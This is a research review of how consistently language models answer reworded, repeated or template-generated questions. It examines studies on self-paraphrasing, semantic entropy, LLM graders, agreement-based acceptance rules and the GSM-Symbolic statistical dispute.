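On the separate benchmarks, larger models were not always more stable. On GSM8K, the share of problems on which the most common result differed from the original fell from 17.7% for the smallest model to 4.1% for the largest. On SimpleQA, the smallest model had the lowest share of the six, 9.1%, compared with 15.0% for the largest, but it did so by declining to answer 90% of the questions, and it got none right. The two most stable models of all 13 on SimpleQA, Qwen-2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B, changed their result on less than 3% of questions and declined 97% and 96% of them. A model that nearly always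 says it doesn't know is stable largely because its response barely depends on the question.

Reasoning helped most when a model could work out the answer. On TruthfulQA, it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 47.4% to 72.9% and cut the share of changed results from 15.7% to 8.0%, although the two runs covered different numbers of questions (382 without reasoning, 262 with it). On SimpleQA, it made the three largest Qwen-3 models less stable. The largest model's share of changed results rose from 15.0% to 20.5%, while its accuracy stayed near 4%. Long reasoning probably does little for a model that has never learned the fact, and may give it more chances to arrive at a guess.

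### Attempts to make answers steadier

Faghih and colleagues tried to put the unretrieved knowledge to use with what they call self-paraphrasing. The model first writes several paraphrases of the question, then reads them together with the original and gives one final answer. On a subset of SimpleQA, six of the seven models they tried gave more right answers. Most of them also gave many more wrong ones:

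| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Not attempted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |

With self-paraphrasing, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave about nine extra wrong answers for each extra right one. Among the questions it attempted, the share it got right fell from 19% to 15%. Self-paraphrasing mainly made such models answer questions they would otherwise have declined. GPT-4o became more cautious instead. Only GPT-4.1 came close to the intended result, with 2.4 points more right answers and almost no more wrong ones.

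Models can be trained to answer more consistently across wordings. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) had two other models paraphrase multiple-choice questions, giving three wordings of each, and presented every wording with the options in eight different orders. The benchmark keeps only questions on which Llama-3.1-8B was right in all eight orders for one or two of the three wordings, so its scores don't show how common instability is among questions in general. Choi's measure of consistency is based on the standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings, averaged over questions. Choi then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, training it further to restate each question and check its choice against a paraphrase. On general knowledge, the average deviation fell from 0.22 to 0.16 and accuracy rose from 78.1% to 79.8%. On mathematics, the deviation also fell, from 0.26 to 0.20, but accuracy dropped from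 73.8% to 68.5%.

*Hallucinations Live in Variance* reports a similar split after compression, which removes some of a model's parameters. Its measure, Semantic Stability, is the average share of a prompt's paraphrases that receive the most common answer. With ten paraphrases, it runs from 10%, when every answer is different, to 100%. The uncompressed Qwen3-0.6B scored 23.8%, and a version with 32% of its parameters removed scored 55.9%.

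Results by subject are much less favourable to compression. After compression, the score rose only from 29.6% to 31.6% on 50 GSM8K prompts and fell from 44.0% to 23.2% on 50 factual prompts. Since the original model scored above its headline figure of 23.8% on both sets, the headline comparison must use other prompts or another way of matching answers. The researchers work at SparseTech, which has a patent pending on its compression research.

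A model can score higher on Semantic Stability by repeating a wrong answer, as one of the researchers' examples shows. Asked for the largest planet, the original model named Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and others, and gave no answer more than twice in ten tries. The compressed model said six times that it was the sun, which raised its stability on that question from 20% to 60%. The researchers warn against using Semantic Stability without an accuracy figure, but they also suggest that safety components in high-risk systems should score above 90%, and they offer no data to support that threshold.

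Semantic Stability also depends on when two answers count as the same, and the researchers state no rule for this. Faghih and colleagues calculated essentially the same measure for the same model on the same benchmark, comparing only the final numbers, and got 67% instead of 30%. The two studies used different paraphrases and prompts, so the matching rule may not explain the whole gap. But *Hallucinations Live in Variance* attributes some of the original model's variation on GSM8K to answer formats. A program that compares raw text would count "42" and "The answer is 42" as different answers.

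### Does rigid scoring create the instability?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that scoring of this kind accounts for much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates, and scored the results in two ways.

The first was the usual automatic method. For multiple-choice questions, a program picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, regardless of what the model would write. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, a program counts the words that the answer shares with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the reference is "50 years". In the second method, another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched the reference.

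On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model as grader, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became steadier, and its average correlation between templates, where 1 means an identical order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the MATH benchmark, where the automatic scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, changing the scoring method made almost no difference. Hua and colleagues also tested Llama-2, an older model, and its standard deviation fell from 14 points to under 2. This suggests that the steadier results came from the change in scoring rather than from improvements in newer models.

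Any report of wild swings in accuracy under automatic scoring is therefore suspect until someone has read the answers. But this argument concerns averages and rankings, and averages can stay the same while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had three students grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, all 12 answers got the same verdict, which the researchers take as evidence that templates hardly affect correctness. On the other 27%, though, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, even with people grading by meaning. That share was 48% on the hard science questions of GPQA-Diamond and 14% on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's overall accuracy varied by half a point.

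Grading errors could account for some of these conflicts. If graders misjudged 1% of answers at random, 11% of the questions with 12 equally good answers would still appear to conflict. The students' agreement with one another was lowest on NarrativeQA and good elsewhere. It was nearly perfect on ARC-Challenge, and high enough on GPQA-Diamond that grading errors are unlikely to explain a figure of 48%. GPT-4.1-mini had the highest rate of identical verdicts, 88%, on SimpleQA. This is weak evidence of reliability, because Faghih and colleagues found the model right on only 16% of SimpleQA questions, so most of its identical verdicts were probably "wrong".

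The 12 templates also leave the question's wording unchanged. They change the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format. For SimpleQA, they only add an opening sentence, such as an invitation to "channel your inner detective". Hua and colleagues showed that average scores can stay stable under such changes, but they did not test what happens when a user words the question differently.

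Faghih and colleagues did test that, and the objection mostly doesn't apply to their scoring. Four graders judged factual answers by meaning, and a label counted only if at least three of them, including both OpenAI models, agreed. Rigid matching therefore cannot explain the 45 answers GPT-4.1 lost and the 46 it gained on SimpleQA. Grading mistakes might explain a few of these changes, but they would inflate the share of sets with conflicting results more, because one misgraded answer is enough to create a conflict but rarely changes which result is most common.

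### Fixed answers and exact repeats

A model that grades answers may itself be sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 models as graders on 880 items. Each item came with two instructions that differed only in wording, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The grader had to choose from a short fixed list, such as yes or no, so a strict scorer could not reject a right answer because of how it was phrased.

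The researchers also sent the same instruction twice to separate the effect of rewording from run-to-run variation. They then subtracted the rate of agreement between two wordings from the rate between exact repeats. When the graders judged whether statements were true, the difference was 5.7 points on average. When they rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, it was 18.1 points. The differences were smaller, at 3.4 and 4.5 points, on the two tasks that asked for a choice between A and B. After accounting for several graders coming from the same company, the researchers could not show that these two differences exceeded 2 points, the smallest effect they had decided to treat as meaningful.

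Hua and colleagues' proposed remedy is thus somewhat sensitive itself, though probably less so in their setting. Their grader had a reference answer, which made its task easier than judging a statement unaided, and replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the grader barely changed the scores. *JudgeSense* is also limited because no independent person checked whether both instructions in each of its 40 pairs call for the same judgement. The researchers had already withdrawn an earlier version in which one template reversed the meaning of the answers, making every grader appear less stable than it was.

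DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the graders, gave the same coherence rating under both wordings for 62% of summaries. When the same wording was repeated, its ratings matched for 67%, so most of the disagreement occurred even without rewording. Faghih and colleagues ran no exact repeats, so some of the changes they recorded for the OpenAI models may be run-to-run variation, which switching off randomness does not fully remove.

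The studies by Faghih, Hua and Choi tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their percentages don't show how unstable newer models are. *JudgeSense* includes several models from 2026. When judging whether statements were true, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer on 99.0% of exact repeats and 96.0% of rewordings, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so on 99.2% and 97.6%. For the much older Llama 3 8B, the figures were 99.8% and 88.4%. *Brittlebench* (2026), which applied meaning-preserving changes to widely used benchmarks, also found that wording still affected frontier models, even with reasoning switched on, and could change which model ranked higher.

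## Whether agreement separates right answers from wrong ones

A shop whose model changes some decisions with the wording could give the model each request in several wordings, accept the decision if it stays the same, and send the remaining requests to an employee. Coverage, which is the share of cases the rule accepts, and accuracy among the accepted cases describe how well the rule works. In the earlier table of four requests, the model's decisions were stable for the lamp and the toaster, so coverage is 50%, and the employee would check only the kettle and the coat. The model was wrong about the toaster, and nobody would check that decision. Accuracy among accepted cases is therefore also 50%, less than the model's 56% over all sixteen decisions.

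*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) evaluated the rule on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia passages. The models worked as agents that could search for and read passages before answering. Each model attempted every question ten times with identical input, and Mehta calculated what would happen if a user accepted an answer only when three attempts agreed. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from Mehta's percentages. They compare the number of wrong answers accepted under the rule with the number that would be accepted if the user randomly picked the same share of questions to check.

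| Model | Right on one attempt | Accepted | Right among accepted | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 questions | Same, with random checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 53.8% | 87.2% | 6.9 | 14.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 61.8% | 87.8% | 7.5 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 55.2% | 88.1% | 6.6 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 64.7% | 73.4% | 17.2 | 18.0 |

The rule worked for three of the models but required a lot of checking. With Claude, a person would have to review 38 of every 100 questions, and the majority answer would already be right on about 28 of those. The rule barely helped with Gemini, because its unanimous answers were hardly more accurate than the rest. The consistency of Gemini's steps predicted accuracy better than the consistency of its answers. The model was right on 86.5% of questions where its ten attempts followed at most two different sequences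 of actions, and on 41.2% of those with four or more.

Some of the stable answers marked wrong were correct. Mehta scored answers by matching text, which marked "Pasek and Paul" wrong because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". Such mismatches made up about 30% of the stable answers marked wrong on the hardest questions, so the rule probably performs somewhat better than the table suggests.

Agreement also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the models' stated confidence did. Researchers often compare such signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For three of the models, Mehta found AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.74 for agreement and 0.48 to 0.55 for stated confidence.

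### Voting and semantic entropy

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues had a model reason through the same question several times, with some randomness, and took the most common final answer. They introduced this vote to raise accuracy, and others later began to treat the size of the majority as a confidence score, as Ding points out in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026).

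Ding tested that second use on the sets of 50 GPT-4.1 answers that Zhang and colleagues reanalysed. The table shows the results on GPQA-Diamond's science questions if a user accepts the most common answer whenever at least 80% of the 50 answers agree.

| Model | Right overall | Accepted | Right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 62% | 64% |
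| GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

GPT-4.1, the largest model, agreed with itself most often and gained least from the rule. Nearly half of its high-agreement answers were wrong. A smaller check on newer models had similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions and was right on 64% of those, compared with 58% overall. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rule raised accuracy from 63% to 80%. A few of the errors may be in the answer key, since Ding found questions on which every model gave the same answer but the key listed a different one.

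Ding also changed the order of the answer options for 48 questions and collected 50 answers for each order. GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Repeating the questions unchanged would not have revealed this, because a model that tends to avoid option D will avoid it in every repeat, and the resulting agreement partly reflects the layout.

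Matching answers are easy to count when each is a letter or a number. For free text, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, grouped a model's answers by meaning and measured how widely they spread. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With natural logarithms, it is 0 when all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.50 when they split eight to two, and 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), the method detected confabulations and also worked on unfamiliar questions. Confabulations are false answers that a model makes up more or less arbitrarily, so they tend to differ between attempts.

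Semantic entropy cannot flag a false answer that a model keeps repeating. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested it on seven datasets with four models. For GPT-5.4, the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.62, and on four datasets it was within 0.02 of 0.5, which is chance level. Depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers fell into a single group for 39 to 99% of the questions the model answered incorrectly, which makes the entropy zero.

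The grouping caused part of this failure. A program put two answers in the same group when numerical summaries of their meaning were similar enough, and a misread digit on a cheque barely changes such a summary. When Pawar and colleagues measured how similar the answers were instead of grouping them, the AUROC for GPT-5.4 rose from 0.50 to 0.77 on handwritten cheques and from 0.49 to 0.75 on financial summaries, because the answers had varied in ways the grouping missed. On the SQuAD reading test and a set of questions about finance and law, the same change raised the AUROC by only 0.03 to 0.07, so repeated errors were probably a larger part of the problem there.

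### Repeating, rewording or adding a sentence

Most of these results come from exact repeats, whereas a tester with a set of variants would look for agreement across wordings. Coverage can also be high with different wordings. On average, the rule would have accepted 70 to 85% of the questions in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. Researchers would have to try both kinds of agreement on the same questions to find out which is better evidence of a right answer.

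Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, did so with 16 models. They also tried a third method, which puts an irrelevant sentence before the question and measures how far the spread of answers shifts. For example, they began a problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace with a remark about tourists at an ancient castle. In this report's terms, the altered question is a mild stress variant. The table gives the average AUROC for each method.

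| Benchmark | Exact repeats | Paraphrases | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school arithmetic) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| High-school statistics | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Paraphrases did slightly worse than exact repeats on all six benchmarks. Wu and colleagues suspect that the paraphrases, which a language model wrote, sometimes changed the question. Rewording a question therefore does not necessarily give a better confidence signal than repeating it.

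The added sentence did best everywhere, but it beat repeats by only 0.02 to 0.08. It leaves the original question intact, so it is less likely to change the meaning. However, its score compares the spread of answers with and without the sentence, so a model that guesses at random both times may show little shift.

How well right answers could be separated from wrong ones depended far more on the benchmark than on the method. On high-school statistics, no method did much better than chance. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of questions in that benchmark that models consistently got wrong, perhaps because the models share misconceptions about statistics.

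### A stricter test accepts fewer answers

Even with exact repeats, the tester can make agreement harder to reach by raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at three temperatures. They counted an answer as stable if at least nine of the ten matched. The table shows three of the models at the lowest and highest temperatures, on tests of general knowledge (MMLU-Redux) and medical knowledge (MedQA).

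| Model and test | Temperature | Average accuracy | Stable | Right among stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, general | 0.3 | 64.5% | 79% | 73% |
| | 1.0 | 61.6% | 50% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, general | 0.3 | 82.6% | 96% | 84% |
| | 1.0 | 82.3% | 87% | 88% |
| BioMistral 7B, medical | 0.3 | 37.1% | 75% | 34% |
| | 1.0 | 32.7% | 35% | 20% |

On general knowledge, a higher temperature made the stable answers more accurate and less common, because it removes most of the weak preferences that pass as stable answers at a low temperature. Suppose a model that answers with a single letter gives its most likely letter 75% of the time at temperature 1 and one other letter the rest of the time, a ratio of 3 to 1. At temperature 0.3, the ratio becomes 3^(1/0.3), or about 39 to 1, and the model gives its most likely letter 97.5% of the time. The chance that at least nine answers in ten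 match is then 98%, compared with 24% at temperature 1.

On the medical questions, a higher temperature usually left accuracy among stable answers unchanged or lowered it. BioMistral's stable answers at temperature 1 were right 20% of the time, the score expected from guessing among five options, so their stability seems to have had little to do with medicine. An older model, Llama 1 7B, gave stable answers to 16 to 20% of the questions, and essentially none of those answers were right. Even a fixed preference for one letter should have produced some right answers, so the program that read the answers may have recorded the same failure ten times. Anyone who uses the rule should therefore check what the repeated answers are.

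### Agreement between different models

A user can also ask several models the same question and accept the majority answer. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models the same 169 multiple-choice questions. They measured agreement between models, which does not show how stable any one model's answers are.

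A median of 88% of the models chose the most common answer when it was right, compared with 56% when it was wrong. At least 80% of the models gave the same answer on more than half of the questions, and that answer was wrong only once, so a user who accepted just those answers would have been right about 99% of the time. Much of the reported correlation of 0.88 between the share of models that chose the most common answer and the share that were right follows from the definitions, because the two numbers are the same whenever the most common answer is right, as it was on 153 questions.

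In a second round, every model first received the same written report on each question, compiled from a radiology reference source. Average accuracy rose from 74% to 81%, and the median size of the majority rose from 85% to 97% of the models. But the number of questions with a wrong majority also rose, from 16 to 20, and the number on which at least 80% of the models agreed on a wrong answer rose from one to three. Up to three of the wrong majorities in each round may be artefacts, because the analysis left out a fifth option that was correct on three questions. Correctness across the panel improved on 45 questions and got worse on 12, and the largest drop in the share of models with the right answer was 74 percentage points. Because the models all read the same report, it could lead many of them to the same wrong answer, and their agreement then looked like independent confirmation.

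How often models share an error also depends on the subject. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different companies solve the same problems. All four gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of the MATH-500 competition mathematics problems, 3.0% of the GPQA science questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. Shared misconceptions or scoring mistakes seem more likely to explain the MMLU-Pro figure than Liu's suggestion that the test's ten answer options force wrong answers to coincide, since more options should make a chance match rarer.

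### Identical lists of the wrong genes

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) examined a task in which a statistical program had already fixed the answer. The program, DESeq2, had compared gene activity in lung tumours and nearby lymph nodes. For each gene, it gave the size of the difference and an adjusted p-value, which is lower when the evidence for a real difference is stronger. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 received a table of these results and had to select genes from it, ten times for each prompt.

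Riasat compared lists by the Jaccard index, the number of genes that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. On a task that asked for the 20 most promising borderline genes, each model returned the same list every time, a stability of 1.00. Agreement with the reference was much lower in several tasks:

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
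|---|---|---|---|
| Genes with a value up to 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Genes between 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Best 20 of 127 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The first two tasks only require reading a column. In the first, no gene passed the 0.05 threshold, so the correct answer was an empty list, and Claude's score implies that it named genes anyway. In the second, 35 genes qualified. Gemini scored 0.28, which matches the score for returning all 127 genes with values up to 0.15 (35/127). In every run of a separate ranking task, Claude listed 20 gene names that did not appear in the table.

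The third task is weaker evidence because its prompt required models to weigh both the size of the difference and the p-value, while the reference list used only the p-value. GPT-5.2 may have scored 0.14 because it followed the instructions, and Gemini may have scored 1.00 because it ignored the size of the difference. Riasat also presents two further prompts as different wordings of one task, but one calls for balancing the two criteria and the other puts the size of the difference first. They are therefore changed-answer variants, for which a different list is the right response. Gemini's two lists had an index of 0.08. Claude's were identical, which counts against it here.

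Riasat also set the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all randomness, so ten matching lists provide little more evidence than one. With every answer stable, the rule would not help, as with the invented model Fixed. The study shows that a model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong on a simple task, but it used only one dataset and a handful of prompts, so it cannot show how often that happens.

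### When the case itself is unclear

Answers can also vary because the case itself has more than one right answer. Pawar and colleagues included a question about how many jurors sit in a criminal trial. The answer key lists 6, 7, 12 and 15 as correct, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gives different numbers on different attempts may know the subject well.

The shop will meet such cases too. Suppose a courier left a parcel with a neighbour on 3 March, the customer collected it on 6 March, and the request to return it came on 3 April. That is 31 days after the first date and 28 after the second. The policy counts from "delivery" but does not define the word. Inconsistent answers from a model would expose this gap, but if the model always refuses the return, nobody will notice that the policy left the question open.

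In *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026), four models read individual conditions from laws and company rules and decided whether a fixed check could settle each one. Checking that a firm keeps its logs for 24 months only requires comparing dates, but deciding whether a disclosure is "adequate" requires judgement. Rhodes called a condition contested when the models did not all give it the same label, and 65% of the conditions from the EU's AI Act were contested.

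Rhodes then placed the conditions in neutral sentence templates that did not change their meaning, and counted how often a model contradicted its own label. Claude Opus did so on 33% of contested conditions and 5% of clear ones, and GPT-4o on 44% and 7%. But Claude Sonnet's rates were similar, at 13% and 10%, and Llama 3.1 contradicted its labels less often on contested conditions (20%) than on clear ones (27%). With paraphrases in place of templates, Sonnet's gap widened to 25% against 8%, and GPT-4o's narrowed to 15% against 8%.

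Rhodes rejects the idea that these conditions are simply unclear, because the models gave firm labels and leaned in different directions, and because a model that recognised real ambiguity should treat it the same way in any wording. These reasons are not decisive. The instructions forbade hedging, so a firm label is weak evidence of confidence. Careful people who draw a vague line in different places would also lean in different directions, and a small change in wording can alter the answer on a case close to anyone's line.

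A further experiment supports both sides. When Rhodes gave the models a detailed procedure with worked examples, the contested share of the AI Act conditions fell from 65% to 34%, so vague instructions had caused much of the disagreement. But across the AI Act and a set of financial rules, the models' new unanimous labels were right only 58% of the time, compared with 89% where they had agreed without the procedure. With a different set of correct examples, the new unanimous labels were right 76% of the time. These percentages are approximate because the reference labels came from another language model. Having several experts label the same conditions independently could settle whether a condition is unclear, in which case the experts would split too, or the model is at fault. Rhodes had only one person sort 53 financial rules, which cannot show whether people would disagree.

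Either way, the accept-if-stable rule correctly sends an unstable borderline case to a person. If the case itself is unclear, that person should seek a better policy or ask the customer a question, and a tester should not count the case against the model.

### What to measure before relying on the rule

The rule helps when a model's errors vary between attempts and when whoever receives the remaining cases does better than the model. The second condition can fail. Ding simulated a system that sent low-agreement questions to a more expensive model. The system got at most 36% right, while GPT-4.1-mini alone got 40%.

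A shop can test both conditions on a sample of requests with known answers. It should compare the errors among accepted decisions with the errors that random checking would miss, because any rule that sends 40% of requests to a competent employee will prevent some errors. The test has to use the same variants, temperature and threshold as the live system. In Pinhanez and colleagues' study, changing only the temperature lowered coverage for Llama 3 8B Instruct from 79% to 50%.

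The test requests must also resemble the ones the model will handle. In Rhodes's study, all four models labelled 33 conditions from regulations as needing only a fixed check, and 32 of those labels were right. With the same panel and threshold, they gave that label to 41 conditions from rules written for a company's credit agent, and only 34 were right, because the models shared a bias towards treating those conditions as mechanical. The accuracy measured on one kind of document would have been misleading for the other.

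Only accepted requests count toward the error rate, so the margin of error is wider than it would be if all the labelled requests counted. If the rule accepts 120 of 200 requests and 14 of those decisions are wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 19%. The error rate may also change when the model does. When Rhodes repeated the classifications months later, three unchanged models gave the same label 97 to 99% of the time, but a fourth, which its provider had upgraded, did not reproduce its earlier labels. The shop would need to measure the error rate again after each update. Between updates, an employee should keep checking a random selection of accepted decisions, because the rule accepts stable mistakes without review.

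## Problems generated from templates and the dispute over GSM-Symbolic

A tester who wants to know how often stable decisions are wrong needs many cases with known answers, and writing them by hand takes time. If the answers can be calculated, a program can write the cases from a template. The tester replaces the names and numbers in a problem with variables, and the program fills in new values and recalculates the answer. The best-known test of this kind, GSM-Symbolic, led to a dispute over whether models scored lower on the new versions because of their own weaknesses or because of how the researchers made them.

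### From one problem to thousands

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print one of the GSM-Symbolic templates in full. Slightly reworded, it reads:

"NAME peels N1 FOOD a minute and fries N2 at a time, which takes T minutes. How many minutes does she need to peel and fry TOTAL of them?"

N1 can be any whole number from 4 to 15, and T any whole number from 5 to 20. N2 runs from 20 to 50 in steps of five, and TOTAL from 60 to 200 in steps of ten. N1 and N2 must both divide TOTAL exactly, so that the answer is a whole number:

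TOTAL / N1 + (TOTAL / N2) × T

If Sophia has 160 shrimps, peels 8 a minute and fries 40 in 15 minutes, she needs 20 minutes to peel them and 4 × 15 = 60 to fry them, or 80 in all. If Claire has 100 onions, peels 5 a minute and fries 25 in 12 minutes, she needs 20 + 48 = 68 minutes. Only about a tenth of the possible combinations of numbers meet both conditions, but that leaves 2,096 problems even if the program doesn't change the name or food.

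A version of a problem that changes only the names is a same-answer variant. Changing the numbers changes the answer but not the method, so a tester can check only whether each answer is right, not whether the model repeats its answer.

### What GSM-Symbolic reported

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made templates from 100 of the GSM8K school word problems and generated 50 versions of each. They suspected that models had seen the published problems in training. They tested 25 models, giving them eight solved examples before each problem and telling them to reason step by step. For another set, they made stress variants by adding a clause to each problem that sounded relevant but should not affect the answer.

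| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27B-it | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly smaller than average, which doesn't affect the total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted them and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant detail did not generally restore its score.

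Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers, and adding steps to a problem lowered scores further. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models cannot reason logically and instead reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. They described what the models do as closer to sophisticated pattern matching than to logical reasoning.

### How far scores vary by chance

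Mirzadeh and colleagues based part of their argument on how much scores varied across the 50 sets, each of which contained one version of every problem. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. The researchers found it striking that scores varied at all when the steps of the solution stayed the same.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) replied in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* that such variation should be expected from a model that sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes. If the model has an independent 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, the standard deviation of its score is 4 points, so scores from 72% to 88% are unremarkable.

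The observed spread was smaller than this calculation predicts. Phi-2's scores had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, compared with 4.9 for independent problems of equal difficulty. Every set used the same 100 templates, and a template that Phi-2 nearly always solves, or nearly always fails, adds almost no variation between sets. The two figures imply a correlation of 1 − 3.56²/4.93², or 0.48, between answering one version of a problem correctly and answering another correctly. This is close to the correlation of 0.5 for the invented model Spread.

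The score on the original problems is also uncertain, because it comes from only 100 answers. Phi-3-medium solved 89 of them, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 81 to 94%, and its average on the variants, 82.5%, falls within that range. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact in their significance tests, which made the drop look significant for most models. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in both scores, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. They then compared seven models, the largest and most recent from each family, and found weak evidence of a general decline (p = 0.047). When they used the smallest model from each family instead, the evidence was even weaker (p = 0.078).

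In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results would not be significant under these assumptions, but rejected the assumptions. They argued that someone who understands a problem should solve every renamed version of it, so even one failure after a success matters, regardless of whether the average score falls. They showed that Gemma2-9B did not meet this standard. This is a reasonable argument about stability. But people don't quite meet the standard either, as Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge, and failing it does not show that a model relies on memorised patterns.

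### A regression that keeps variants of one problem together

The test that Ivanova and colleagues used treats originals and variants as two unrelated groups, although every variant has a counterpart among the originals. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the 100 originals and 5,000 variants on 20 of the open models and used this link. They fitted a mixed model, a regression that gives each problem its own baseline difficulty:

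Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id)

- Correct is 1 if the language model solved the problem and 0 if it didn't.
- The sign ~ means that the regression predicts what stands on the left from what stands on the right.
- Variant is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a generated version. Its coefficient is the quantity in dispute.
- (1|Id) gives each template its own starting level. The 1 stands for this level, and Id is the template's number, which an original shares with its 50 variants.

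Because the outcome is either right or wrong, the regression works with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × Variant + u(Id)

Here p is the chance of a right answer, b₀ is the general level, b₁ is the effect of using a variant, and u(Id) is how much easier or harder a template is than average. The regression assumes that the values of u follow a bell curve. For the base version of Gemma-2-9B, replacing the original problem with a variant multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.43. This lowers an 80% chance of success (odds of 4 to 1) to 63% (1.72 to 1), but a 99% chance only to 98%. Differences between templates matter far more. The standard deviation of u for the same model is 3.19, so the odds for a template one standard deviation easier than average are about 24 times those for an average template.

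Długosz and colleagues then resampled the templates to measure the uncertainty in b₁. They drew 100 templates at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and refitted the regression to the originals and all the variants of the templates drawn. They did this 2,000 times for each language model. If nearly all the estimates of b₁ are below zero, the decline probably does not depend on which problems happened to be in the test.

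Resampling single questions instead would treat all 5,100 answers as independent. With a correlation of 0.5, however, 50 variants of a template provide only about as much information as two unrelated problems. Resampling whole templates keeps related answers together and gives a realistic margin of error. It also addresses the tester's question of whether another 100 school problems would have shown the same decline.

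Eight of the 20 models showed a significant effect. When there is no effect, a test at the usual 5% level still gives a false alarm about one time in 20. After a correction for this, only the effect for Phi-2 remained significant, with its score falling from 60.0% to 39.7%. The count also depends on the method, since a simpler calculation without resampling had found significant effects in ten models.

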